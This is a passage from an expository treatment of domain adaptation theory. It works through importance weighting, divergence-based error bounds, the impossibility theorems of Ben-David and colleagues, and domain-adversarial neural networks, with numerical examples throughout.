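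Mohri's later lecture slides, also titled *Domain Adaptation*, give a revised bound without this weakness. It takes the minimum over all pairs of reference classifiers instead of fixing the pair as h_S* and h_T*. Both classifiers can be h*, which minimises the joint error, so the revised bound is never larger than the joint-error bound. In the example, choosing A for both gives 0.11, the true error. But choosing h itself for both gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h) + disc, which is true but uninformative. The revised bound is tighter because it relies more on the target error, which nobody can compute without target labels.

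### Weighting the source examples

Another approach corrects the source sample itself and adds no distance to the error. Under covariate shift the two domains share one labelling function f. If overlap also holds, every target input x has an importance weight w(x) = D_T(x)/D_S(x), and

ε_T(h) = sum over x of D_T(x) |h(x) − f(x)|

= sum over x of D_S(x) w(x) |h(x) − f(x)|

= average of w(x) |h(x) − f(x)| over source inputs

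The first line assumes covariate shift, so f is the same in both domains. The second multiplies and divides by D_S(x), which is possible only where D_S(x) is not zero. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) The result is an equation that involves neither the joint error nor a hypothesis class. The method is usually traced to Shimodaira (2000), who studied covariate shift in statistical models and proposed weighting each example's log-likelihood by the ratio D_T(x)/D_S(x). The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answer.

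In the earlier example, defect reviews make up 5% of book reviews and 50% of kitchen reviews, and the classifier errs on 40% of defect reviews and 5% of the others. If reviews of each type are alike in both domains, a defect review has weight 0.50/0.05 = 10 and any other review has weight 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. The weighted average error over book reviews is 0.05 × 10 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.53 × 0.05 = 0.225. This equals the target error, and the calculation uses no labelled kitchen reviews.

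A learner can also train on the weighted error, which minimises an estimate of the target error instead of the source error. In practice it has to estimate the weights too. It can do this with a domain classifier that outputs the probability p(x) that an input x comes from the target. If the source and target samples are the same size, the weight is p(x)/(1 − p(x)), so errors in p(x) lead to errors in the weights.

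### Why large weights raise the variance

The equation holds for the average over the whole source distribution, but a learner has only n examples. How far the sample average strays depends on the variance of weight times loss, and since the loss is at most 1, that variance is at most

d₂ = average of w(x)² over source inputs

The logarithm of d₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the target and the source distribution. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) point out simple cases in which weighting fails, and prove guarantees for unbounded weights whose second moment, d₂, is finite.

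The simplest case has a finite class and weights of at most M. Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, then gives the following. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ (weighted error on the sample) + √( 2 d₂ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + 2M (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 3n

Without a shift, d₂ and M are both 1, and the two added terms add up to 0.15 for a million classifiers, 1,600 reviews and δ = 0.05. In the example with defect reviews, d₂ is 5.3 and M is 10, and the terms add up to 0.40. The square-root term is as large as it would be with n/d₂ unweighted examples, so the 1,600 book reviews have the same effect on it as about 300 unweighted ones.

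The reason is that most of the estimate comes from a few reviews. A sample of 1,600 book reviews contains about 80 defect reviews, and these supply 0.200 of the estimated 0.225. Each one the classifier gets wrong adds 0.6 percentage points to the estimate. The standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 1.0 point for an estimate from 1,600 labelled kitchen reviews.

The problem is much worse for rarer types. Suppose a type makes up one in 100,000 book reviews but a tenth of kitchen reviews, so its weight is 10,000. The weighted estimate is still right on average over all samples, but it is badly wrong in almost every one. 98% of samples of 1,600 book reviews miss the type, so their estimates leave out a tenth of the target domain. In the remaining samples, each misclassified review of this type adds 6.25 to an estimate of an error rate that cannot exceed 1.

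With continuous inputs, d₂ can be infinite even when every target input is possible in the source. For two normal distributions with the same mean, this happens when the target's variance is at least twice the source's. One remedy is to cap the largest weights, which lowers the variance of the weighted average, but that average then no longer equals the target error.

Mansour and colleagues had already proposed weighting the source points to minimise the discrepancy between the reweighted source sample and the target sample, rather than to match the two densities. The discrepancy counts only differences that pairs of classifiers from H can detect. For threshold classifiers on a line, each source point receives the share of target points that lie between it and the next source point. If source points at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 have two, five and three target points to their right before the next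 one, their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

If a region that H can mark off contains target points but no source points, its source share stays at zero under any weights, so reweighting cannot bring the discrepancy below the region's target share. In the example, that share is 0.5, because half of the target points lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Transfer can work in one direction only

In the worked example with thresholds, the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the target inputs are uniform on [0.2, 1], and the learned classifier has a source error of 0.02. The importance weight is 1.25 between 0.2 and 1 and zero below 0.2. If no weight exceeds M, the weighted average is at most M times the source error, so

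ε_T(h) ≤ 1.25 × 0.02 = 0.025

This equals the true target error because all of the classifier's mistakes lie where the weight is largest. The joint-error bound gave 0.22. The second moment d₂ is also 1.25, so 1,600 source examples give an effective sample size of 1,280, the number expected to fall inside the target's range. For the defect reviews, the same calculation gives 10 × 0.0675 = 0.675, three times the true error of 0.225.

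Now swap the domains, so that the source covers [0.2, 1] and the target covers [0, 1]. The weight is 0.8 on the source's range. Below 0.2 the source density is zero and there is no weight at all. The weighted average then accounts for 80% of the target inputs, and on the other 20% the classifier may be always right or always wrong:

0.8 × ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) ≤ 0.8 × ε_S(h) + 0.2

A classifier with no source errors can have any target error from 0 to 0.2, and more source data does not narrow that range. Choosing weights to minimize discrepancy does not help either, because the region the source does not cover keeps the discrepancy at 0.2 or more.

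The HΔH-divergence and the L1 distance are symmetric, so both are 0.4 in either direction. The largest weight, d₂ and the share of target inputs outside the source's range differ between the two directions because they depend on which domain is the source.

On real data, the increase in error also depends on the direction of transfer. In the review experiments of *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation*, transfer from books to kitchen products raised error by 9.3 percentage points, and transfer from kitchen products to books raised it by 13.2. One pair of domains does not show the cause, but no symmetric distance could have predicted a difference.

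### Later versions of the divergence term

Most later bounds keep the form "source error plus a distance plus a remainder" and change the distance. One line of work, PAC-Bayes, averages over pairs of classifiers instead of taking the worst pair. It concerns a randomised classifier, which draws a member of H from a distribution ρ each time it labels an input. Suppose one draws two members independently. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right, so in either domain

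average error = ½ × (probability that they disagree) + (probability that both are wrong)

The target error therefore exceeds the source error by half the change in disagreement plus the change in how often both are wrong. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the change in disagreement. Estimating the other term requires target labels, and that term can be the larger one, because the members of H still agree with each other if they all make the same new mistake on target inputs.

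The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. For the two uniform distributions above, W is 0.1. W can bound the error of predictors whose scores lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most K per unit of distance between inputs. The gap |h(x) − h′(x)| between two such predictors' scores changes by at most 2K per unit, so its average differs between the domains by at most 2K × W. In the proof of the joint-error bound, 2K × W can replace the divergence term, leaving λ unchanged. A yes-or-no classifier has no finite K because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary.

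An f-divergence is an average, over source inputs, of some convex function of the importance weight that is zero when the weight is 1. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of w ln w. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* restricts such divergences to what H can detect. In the KL version, the classifier h stays fixed and h′ ranges over H. If p and q are the probabilities that h and h′ disagree on a source and on a target input, the measure is

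D = the largest value of q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) over all h′ in H

and the bound is ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √(2D) + λ. For the learned threshold of 0.52, D is 0.029 and the bound is 0.26, a little worse than the 0.22 from the HΔH-divergence.

Wang and Mao count the asymmetry of their measure as an advantage. In the swapped case, let the correct label be 0 everywhere and let the classifier predict 1 for inputs below 0.2. The classifier is right on every source input but wrong on 20% of target inputs, which makes D infinite. The infinite value reflects the missing overlap, but it makes the bound vacuous, whereas the HΔH-divergence gave 0.2, the true error. Their version without λ still contains the disagreement between the two labelling functions, which nobody can compute without target labels.

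Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, work on a harder setting, in which the learner has labelled data from several domains and no data at all from the target. Their bound has no λ. To the source error it adds two terms:

- for each class, the change in its frequency times the source error within that class;
- for each class, its target frequency times the Wasserstein distance between its source and target inputs, multiplied by a constant for how fast the loss can change.

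In the earlier example of a disease whose infection rate falls from 20% to 2%, a classifier that predicts infection from fever misses 20% of infected people and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its source error is 0.12. The frequency term is 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.054, and the Wasserstein term is zero because the symptoms are unchanged. The bound is 0.174, and the true target error is 0.102. Computing both terms requires knowing how often each class occurs in the target and how each class's inputs are distributed there.

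Yeom and colleagues replace the Wasserstein term with a quantity that a learner can minimise, the sum of a training loss, the scatter of each class and the diameter of the feature space. A Wasserstein distance never exceeds the diameter, so this sum is never a tighter limit than the diameter alone. The training loss may still be a good guide for learning, but the bound does not show this.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, treats data that alternate between a calm and a crisis state. If the share of crisis data is π in training and p later, the error changes by exactly (p − π) × (crisis error − calm error). For the defect reviews, the change is (0.50 − 0.05) × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.1575, which raises the error from 6.75% to 22.5%. Applying the joint-error bound to the two states gives a penalty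 of |p − π| × (½ d_HΔH + λ), so the divergence and λ matter little when the mix hardly changes. But p is unknown during training, and on stock-index data the penalty tracked the real gaps only when Poudel computed it from the crisis share that later occurred.

The table sets out, for each approach, how it measures the change of domain and what it leaves unknown.

| Approach | Measure of the change | What unlabelled target inputs do not reveal |
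|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy (Mansour and colleagues) | Worst pair in H, for general losses | Error of the best target classifier and its distance from the best source classifier |
| Importance weights (Cortes and colleagues) | Weights on source examples, with d₂ for the sampling error | Whether the labelling function is the same |
| PAC-Bayes | Average pair instead of the worst pair | Change in how often both classifiers are wrong |
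| Wasserstein | Cost of moving one distribution onto the other | λ |
| KL version (*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*) | Worst partner for a fixed h, one direction only | λ, or the disagreement between the labelling functions |
| Class by class (Yeom and colleagues) | Class frequencies and Wasserstein distance within each class | Both measures |
| Calm and crisis states (Poudel) | Change in the mix times the divergence between the states | λ, and the future mix if the inputs have yet to arrive |

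## 2010 to 2014: proofs that unlabelled inputs cannot settle the matter

The bounds that add a distance between the domains to the source error also contain a term that we cannot estimate from target inputs alone. This term might remain because the proofs are too weak to remove it or because the learners are too simple. Most of the learners in those proofs train on the source data and use the target inputs only to assess the result. A learner that also used the target inputs to choose its classifier might do better. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether any learner could do better.

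Ben-David et al. (2010) define a learner as any function that takes m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs and returns a classifier, which need not belong to H. They consider three assumptions, namely covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small joint error λ. By the joint-error bound, a small divergence and a small λ together are enough for adaptation to succeed. The open question was whether covariate shift, on which many adaptation methods rely, could replace either one.

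### A small divergence with a large error

Twelve evenly spaced points on a line alternate between target and source, starting with a target point. All six target points have label 1, and all six source points have label 0. H is again the class of threshold classifiers, which output 1 below the threshold.

The points alternate, so the interval between two thresholds contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other, and half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 1/6. The best joint classifier has its threshold just after the first target point. It labels that point and all six source points correctly but mislabels the other five target points, so λ is 5/6. Any threshold that labels every source point correctly is at or below the first source point, so it mislabels at least five of the six target points.

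With k points in each domain, half the divergence is 1/k and λ is 1 − 1/k. More points therefore bring the divergence as close to 0 as one likes while the target error approaches 1. (The paper prints ξ and 1 − ξ, where ξ is the gap between neighbouring points. Those values are correct only up to constant factors, since ξ is 2/23 for six points.)

Covariate shift holds in this example because the domains share no inputs, so no input can have two different labels. Ben-David and colleagues add that requiring overlap would change little. Suppose a millionth of the source distribution is spread over the six target points, with their correct label 1. Every target input can now occur in the source and has an importance weight of about a million. But a sample of 1,600 source examples has only a 0.16% chance of including any of these points, so the learner almost always receives the same data as before.

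The divergence between thriller and refrigerator reviews may be small for classifiers that look only at the words, even though "It kept me awake all night" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about a refrigerator.

### A large divergence with no error

Now let the source inputs be uniform on [0.4, 0.6] and the target inputs uniform on the rest of [0, 1]. In both domains the correct label is 1 below 0.5 and 0 above, and the learned threshold is 0.51. The source error is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 contains all source inputs and no target inputs, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1, its maximum. The threshold 0.5 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0, and the bound is 0.05 + 1 + 0 = 1.05.

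The true target error is 0, because no target input lies between 0.5 and 0.51. Any threshold classifier with a source error below 50% has its threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 and labels every target input correctly. Ten labelled source examples are nearly always enough to find such a classifier. If both labels occur among them, every threshold that fits them lies in that range, and the chance of seeing only one label is 0.2%.

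Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, argue that divergences which enter a bound by addition are too pessimistic for cases of this kind. They compare the two errors of each classifier directly. Write the excess error of h as its error minus the lowest error in H. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C gives

(excess target error of h)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source error of h) for every h in H

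In the example above, no threshold classifier has a target error larger than its source error, so the inequality holds with ρ = 1 and C = 1. By this measure, transfer is at least as easy as if the distribution had not changed.

One of their own examples has source inputs uniform on [0, 2], target inputs uniform on [0, 1] and a true threshold of 0.5. A threshold classifier's target error is then at most twice its source error, so the target error falls to zero as the source sample grows. But half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5, because the interval from 1 to 2 holds half of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, so the joint-error bound stays above 0.5 however many labelled source examples there are.

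The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. In a simplified version of another of their examples, the correct label is 0 everywhere on [0, 1]. The target inputs are uniform and the source inputs have density 2x, so few source inputs lie near 0. A classifier that predicts 1 below a threshold t and 0 above it has source error t² and target error t. This makes ρ equal to 2, and a source error of 1% means a target error of 10%. If the domains are swapped, ρ is 1/2 and a source error of 10% means a target error of 1%. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.25 in both directions.

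Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly assume that the best source classifier is also the best target classifier, which nobody can check without target labels. If the target inputs above 0.6 in the first example had the label 1 instead of 0, the source data and the target inputs would not change. Covariate shift would still hold because the domains share no inputs, but the threshold of 0.51 would be wrong on half of the target.

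### The same data with opposite outcomes

Examples 7 and 8 by Ben-David and colleagues differ only in the target labels. Both depend on a small number ε, set here to 0.1. The source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and are labelled 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The target inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1], and their labels are all 1 in Example 7 and all 0 in Example 8.

A threshold classifier trained on a large source sample settles at a threshold of 0.7. It misclassifies only the source inputs above 0.9, and its source error is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for a threshold at 1. It labels every target input 0, which is always wrong in Example 7 and always right in Example 8.

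Reweighting has the opposite effect. To make the source sample resemble the target inputs, it puts almost all of the weight on the roughly 160 of 1,600 examples above 0.9. These all have the label 1, so the learned threshold moves to 1 and the classifier labels every target input 1. It is always right in Example 7 and always wrong in Example 8.

| | Example 7 (target labels all 1) | Example 8 (target labels all 0) |
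|---|---|---|
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bound for the source-trained classifier | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Target error of the source-trained classifier | 1 | 0 |
| Target error after reweighting | 0 | 1 |

For general ε, half the divergence is 1 − ε, and λ is 2ε in Example 7 and ε in Example 8. Since λ can be arbitrarily small in both, a small λ does not guarantee that the source-trained classifier has low target error. The bound is vacuous in both examples, but it is close to the true error in Example 7 and far above it in Example 8.

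Assuming covariate shift would be enough to decide between these two examples. Source examples above 0.9 have the label 1, so under that assumption target examples there must have it too, which rules out Example 8. The proof of the first theorem uses alternating points again, so that covariate shift no longer decides between the cases.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 applies to any class H that, on some set of inputs, can mark off more than two different subsets with the label 1, where of any two such subsets one contains the other. Threshold classifiers meet this condition, and Ben-David and colleagues note that the theorem also covers linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. For every ε > 0, there are a source distribution over labelled inputs and a target distribution over inputs such that, for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, some labelling function f satisfies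 the following:

1. If f labels the target inputs, λ is at most ε.
2. The source domain and the target domain labelled by f satisfy covariate shift.
3. With probability at least 1/2 over the two samples, the learner's classifier has a target error of at least 1/2.

Theorem 2 applies to any H whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which includes any class with a finite VC dimension over infinitely many inputs. Its statement is the same except that the first condition now requires the HΔH-divergence to be at most ε.

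The two distributions are chosen first and do not depend on the learner. The labelling function is chosen last, so it can depend on the learner and on the sample sizes. No amount of source data or unlabelled target data helps, and neither would exact knowledge of both input distributions.

The proof of Theorem 1 starts from Examples 7 and 8 and changes the inputs above 0.9. Many evenly spaced points fill that interval. The source inputs there fall only on the odd-numbered points, all with the label 1, and the target inputs fall only on the even-numbered points. There are two candidate labelling functions. Both agree with the source labels wherever source inputs occur, but g labels the even-numbered points 1 and g′ labels them 0. The argument then runs as follows:

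1. The domains share no inputs, so covariate shift holds under g and under g′.
2. λ is at most 0.2 under g, because a threshold at 1 fits the target perfectly, and at most 0.1 under g′, because a threshold at 0.7 does. Shrinking the interval makes both as small as required.
3. The learner receives source labels and target inputs, and these have the same distribution whether the target labels follow g or g′.
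4. Suppose the learner's classifier labels a share q of the target inputs 1. Its target error is 1 − q under g and q under g′. The two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
5. Every possible pair of samples therefore leads to an error of at least 1/2 under g or under g′. One of the two functions must account for at least half of the probability, and f is that function.

The proof of Theorem 2 applies the same steps to the first example, where the source points all have the label 0. In the target domain, g labels every point 1 and g′ labels every point 0. With six points in each domain, λ is 5/6 under g and 0 under g′, although the source data, the target inputs and the divergence are the same. So no method can estimate λ from unlabelled data, even roughly, without further assumptions.

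### What follows for scores computed without target labels

By step 3, the labelled source data and target inputs have the same distribution under g and g′. Any number a program computes from them, such as an estimated divergence, an average importance weight, the classifier's confidence or a novelty score, therefore also has the same distribution under both. For any given pair of samples, that number is the same whichever function is correct, so a warning based on it goes off under both functions or neither.

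In the proof of Theorem 1, the source-trained classifier has a target error of 1 under g and 0 under g′. An estimate of this error within 0.4 of the truth under one function is off by at least 0.6 under the other. A valid upper bound that uses only the data and the fact that λ is at most 0.2 must therefore be 1, and a valid lower bound must be 0. A more careful proof could not tighten the vacuous joint-error bound in Example 8, because any tighter bound from the same information would be invalid in Example 7.

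Labels remove the difficulty at once. One labelled target input is enough to tell g from g′.

### What the theorems leave open

Ben-David and colleagues call a small divergence and a small λ "necessary" only in the sense that, if either assumption is dropped, the remaining ones no longer guarantee success for every pair of domains. Learning can still succeed on a particular pair, as it did with source inputs on [0.4, 0.6], where the divergence was at its maximum.

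When λ and d_HΔH are both small, the simplest learner, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on a large source sample, has low target error. Its source error is at most about λ, since the source error of h* is no larger than λ. By the joint-error bound, its target error is then at most about 2λ + ½ d_HΔH. If λ is 0.02 and ½ d_HΔH is 0.03, the limit is 0.07 plus a sampling term. This argument does not assume covariate shift, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions and is redundant when both hold.

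The theorems also concern the worst case. In the proof of Theorem 1, g′ changes the label from each point to the next, which few people would expect of a real task. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) replaces the worst case with an average by putting a probability distribution over possible triples of source distribution, target distribution and labelling function. It measures how uncertain the target labels remain once the learner has seen both samples, and proves that this uncertainty gives a lower limit on the error of any learner.

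In the example with g and g′, suppose both functions are equally probable beforehand. The samples do not change these odds, so each target label still has one bit of uncertainty and no learner has an average error below 1/2. If g′ instead has a probability of 1%, a learner that always predicts with g has an average error of 1%, and the uncertainty is 0.08 bits. But the 1% is a judgement made before seeing the data, and the samples provide no evidence for or against it.

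### Hardness when the domains overlap well

The two theorems rely on domains that share few or no inputs. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) considered much more favourable conditions, in which covariate shift holds and no set of inputs is more than twice as probable in the target as in the source, so no importance weight exceeds 2. The learner also knows a class H_T of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the target.

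Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, s the number of labelled source examples and t the number of unlabelled target inputs. Some class H_T exists for which no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X| )

where ε + δ is below 1/2. With ε and δ both 0.1, a million possible inputs require at least 775 examples and a trillion require about 775,000. The number of examples needed thus depends on the size of the input space, whereas in ordinary learning it depends on the VC dimension.

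A simple construction shows where the square root comes from. A random half of the inputs are labelled 1 and the rest are labelled 0. The source distribution is uniform over all inputs, and the target is uniform either over the inputs labelled 1 or over those labelled 0. H_T contains only two classifiers, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs 0, and one of them is perfect on the target. To find out which, the learner has to see a target input that also occurs in the labelled source sample. With s source examples and t target examples, the expected number of such matches is s × t/|X|. With 1,600 examples from each domain and a trillion possible inputs, the chance of a single match is about 1 in 390,000.

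Here too, a single labelled target example would give the answer. The HΔH-divergence for this class is 0 because its two classifiers disagree on every input in both domains. λ is 0.5 because each classifier is wrong on half of the source.

With 1,600 yes-or-no word features there are 2^1600 possible reviews, and the lower bound requires more than 10^240 examples. Sentiment classifiers still transfer between products. The bound does not describe them because their labels are not random across inputs, but it does show that covariate shift and bounded weights alone cannot explain why they transfer.

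### Assumptions that help

A class that fits the source perfectly is much more useful than one that fits the target perfectly. If the learner knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains a perfect source classifier, it can make its source error arbitrarily small with enough labelled source data. If the weights are at most 2, the target error is at most twice the source error. Ben-David points out that the learner then needs no target data. This guarantee does not apply to the construction with random labels, because no small class fits the source there.

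Another useful assumption is that similar inputs have similar labels. The strict version, a Lipschitz condition, requires the labels of two inputs to differ by at most K times the distance between them. For labels of 0 and 1, this means inputs with opposite labels are at least 1/K apart. Ben-David calls this condition unrealistically optimistic for natural tasks. The weaker version, probabilistic Lipschitzness, allows a share φ(K) of inputs to break the condition. It formalizes the idea that the boundary between the classes runs through regions with few inputs.

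Under this assumption a very simple method works: give each target input the label of its nearest source example. Ben-David reports a guarantee that he proved with Urner and Shalev-Shwartz for inputs in the d-dimensional unit cube. If every region is at least c times as probable in the source as in the target, the average target error with m source examples is at most

2 × (lowest possible target error) + φ(K) + 4K (√d / c) × m^(−1/(d+1))

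The last term goes to zero as m grows, so a large enough source sample makes up for coming from the wrong distribution. Ben-David and Urner (2014) put this question in the title of a journal article, *Domain adaptation-can quantity compensate for quality?*

With K = 5, c = 1/2 and labels without noise, the last term falls to 0.1 with about 180 million source examples in two dimensions and about 10^34 in ten. Ben-David and Urner proved that part of this requirement is unavoidable, since the total sample must still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when the labels meet the strict condition.

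They also found that most of this sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, which are easier to collect. Their method assumes that the labelling rule keeps target inputs with opposite labels at least a certain distance apart, and that some classifier in H does the same. It divides the cube into small boxes, discards source examples from boxes that contain no target input, and trains on the rest. The number of labelled source examples needed then depends on the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning, while the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows with the number of boxes. With ten dimensions and a separation of 0.5, there are about 280 million boxes.

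This method uses the target inputs to identify which source examples are relevant. The labels still come from the source, and the separation assumption justifies applying them to nearby target inputs. The method does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the labelling functions in those theorems have no such separation.

In some problems the learner needs target inputs. This can happen when the classifier must come from a fixed class, for instance so that users can interpret it. Suppose the only possible inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1, and the source gives each a probability of one third. The classifier can only split the line at one point and assign a label to each side. No such classifier is right on all three inputs, but one is right on −1 and 0 and another on 0 and 1, so the learner needs target inputs to choose between them.

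The target distribution puts probability 1/2 on 0 and 1/2 on one of the other two inputs. A learner that sees only source data, however much, must get one of the three inputs wrong without knowing which one the target leaves out, so its error is at least 1/2 on one of the two possible targets. Ten unlabelled target inputs almost always solve the problem, because the chance that all ten are 0 is about 0.1%.

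## 2015 to 2020: networks trained to make two domains look alike

Under the joint-error bound, the target error is at most the source error plus half the HΔH-divergence plus the joint error λ. A learner can estimate the first two terms from its data, and the divergence depends on how the inputs are represented, as the word-tagging tests of 2006 showed. Neural networks learn their own representations, which made it practical to search for ones that lower the divergence. Their hidden layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer uses these to pick a label.

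In *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), Ajakan, Germain and colleagues trained small networks to find features that predict the source labels but not the domain. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues extended the method to deep networks and images.

### The training objective

A domain-adversarial network has three parts. A feature extractor g turns an input x into features g(x), a label classifier h predicts the label from the features, and a domain classifier estimates the probability that the features come from the target domain. The objective is

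E = (average label loss on source inputs) − μ × (average domain loss on source inputs + average domain loss on target inputs)

where each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer, and μ is a positive weight. The domain classifier learns to make its own loss small. The feature extractor and the label classifier learn to make E small, so the feature extractor both helps the label classifier and hinders the domain classifier.

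Ordinary training adjusts every part of a network to lower a single loss. To train all three parts in one run, Ganin and colleagues insert a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the correction signal by −1 as it travels back to the feature extractor. The domain classifier therefore learns to tell the domains apart, while the feature extractor learns features that make this harder.

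The weight μ sets how much source accuracy the network may give up to hide the domain. If the features reveal nothing about the domain, the best domain classifier always answers one half, and its two losses add up to 2 ln 2, or 1.39. The sum falls to 0 if the classifier separates the domains perfectly. In the review experiments, Ganin and colleagues most often selected a μ of about 0.31. At that value, hiding the domain completely can lower E by up to 0.43, so training may accept a rise of that size in the label loss.

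### From the objective to the bound

The usual estimate of the H-divergence falls as a domain classifier makes more errors. Ganin and colleagues replace the number of errors with the logarithmic loss, which a network can minimise by gradient descent. Features that raise the loss of the best domain classifier lower an estimate of the divergence between the two feature distributions. The joint-error bound holds for features as it does for raw inputs, so the objective combines substitutes for the two terms a learner can compute, the source error and the divergence.

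The estimate used in place of the H-divergence is only a lower bound on it for the same class of domain classifiers, because the logarithmic loss, with logarithms to base 2, is never smaller than the error. Ganin and colleagues also rely on the 2006 theorem, which requires the domain classifier's class to include the label classifier's, but the corrected proof of 2007 requires the richer class HΔH. Finally, the domain classifier in a training run is a single network that may not be the best one, so another might still separate the domains when it fails.

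### Early results

In a 2015 experiment, Ganin and colleagues trained a network on about 500,000 images of numbers generated from computer fonts and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Domain-adversarial training closed almost 80% of the gap in accuracy between a network trained on the synthetic images alone and one trained on labelled photographs. An older method of aligning features slightly lowered accuracy on the same task. But Zhao and colleagues point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that domain-adversarial training failed when the source was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

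The gain on product reviews was much smaller. Over twelve pairs of product types, average accuracy was 76.3% with domain-adversarial training and 76.1% for the same network without it. Using features learned by reconstructing inputs from corrupted copies raised accuracy to 81.3% with domain-adversarial training and 80.3% without it. Yet the domains were easier to tell apart in these features than in the raw data, which Ganin and colleagues remark seems to contradict the theory. The error can fall while its upper bound rises, so the result is consistent with the bound, but here the divergence poorly predicted which features would transfer.

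μ is hard to choose because there are no target labels to test on. Ganin and colleagues use "reverse validation" on the reviews. They label the target inputs with the trained network, train a second network on those labels with the source as its target domain, and test it on held-out source labels. A good score shows that the two networks agree, but not that the first network's target labels are correct.

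### Two intervals mapped onto one

Zhao and colleagues asked whether zero divergence and zero source error guarantee a low target error. Zero divergence alone does not, since a network can achieve it by mapping every input to the same features, which are useless for prediction. The training objective would reject that network because its source error would be high. In their main example, however, divergence and source error are both zero, and the target error is still high.

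The source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −1/2 and 0 below. The target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and 0 above. The classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 labels every input in both domains correctly.

Now let the features be x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Both domains become uniform on (0, 1), so no domain classifier can beat chance. On the features, the source label is 1 above 1/2 and the target label is 1 below 1/2. Whatever a classifier answers at a given point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. For every classifier h on these features,

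ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1

and the classifier with no source errors is wrong on every target input.

| | Raw inputs, output 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 | Shared features, output 1 above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence (interval classifiers) | 1 | 0 |
| λ | 0 | 1 |
| Bound | 1 | 1 |
| Target error | 0 | 1 |

The bound is true but vacuous in both columns. Aligning the domains lowered the divergence by 1 and raised λ by 1. In the original theorem, λ is fixed because the inputs and the hypothesis class are fixed. When a network learns the features, λ changes with them, and the training objective has no term that measures this change.

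A learner that left the inputs unchanged would have done better here. An interval classifier with no source errors starts at −1/2 and ends somewhere to the right of the source inputs. Its target error is at most 1/2, and it is 0 if the interval ends at 3/2. Reverse validation would not reveal the problem either. If the second network aligns the domains by the same shift, it recovers every source label, so the aligned features get a perfect score.

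### Features that fit the source for the wrong reason

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. They let H contain every classifier that can be formed by adding a final layer to one of a fixed set of feature extractors. Choosing one extractor restricts H to a subset, which cannot raise the divergence or lower λ. Minimising the source error and the divergence over extractors therefore does not minimise the bound.

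In one example, the inputs are points in a square whose two coordinates run from −1 to 1. Source inputs fall in the upper left and lower right quarters, and target inputs fall in the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The network can keep only one coordinate.

If the network keeps the vertical coordinate, a threshold at 0 classifies every input correctly in both domains. If it keeps the horizontal one, the rule "1 on the left, 0 on the right" is right on every source input and wrong on every target input. Both coordinates are uniform between −1 and 1 in both domains, so the divergence is 0 whichever one the network keeps. The source error is also 0 in both cases, so training to minimize these two quantities does not favor the vertical coordinate.

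In this example, some features work perfectly on both domains, and the labelling rule is the same everywhere. Johansson and colleagues conclude that even these strong assumptions are not enough without overlap or some other assumption, which agrees with the impossibility theorems of 2010. They also point out that covariate shift may hold for the inputs but fail for the features, as happens here if the network keeps only the horizontal coordinate.

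### Unequal label frequencies

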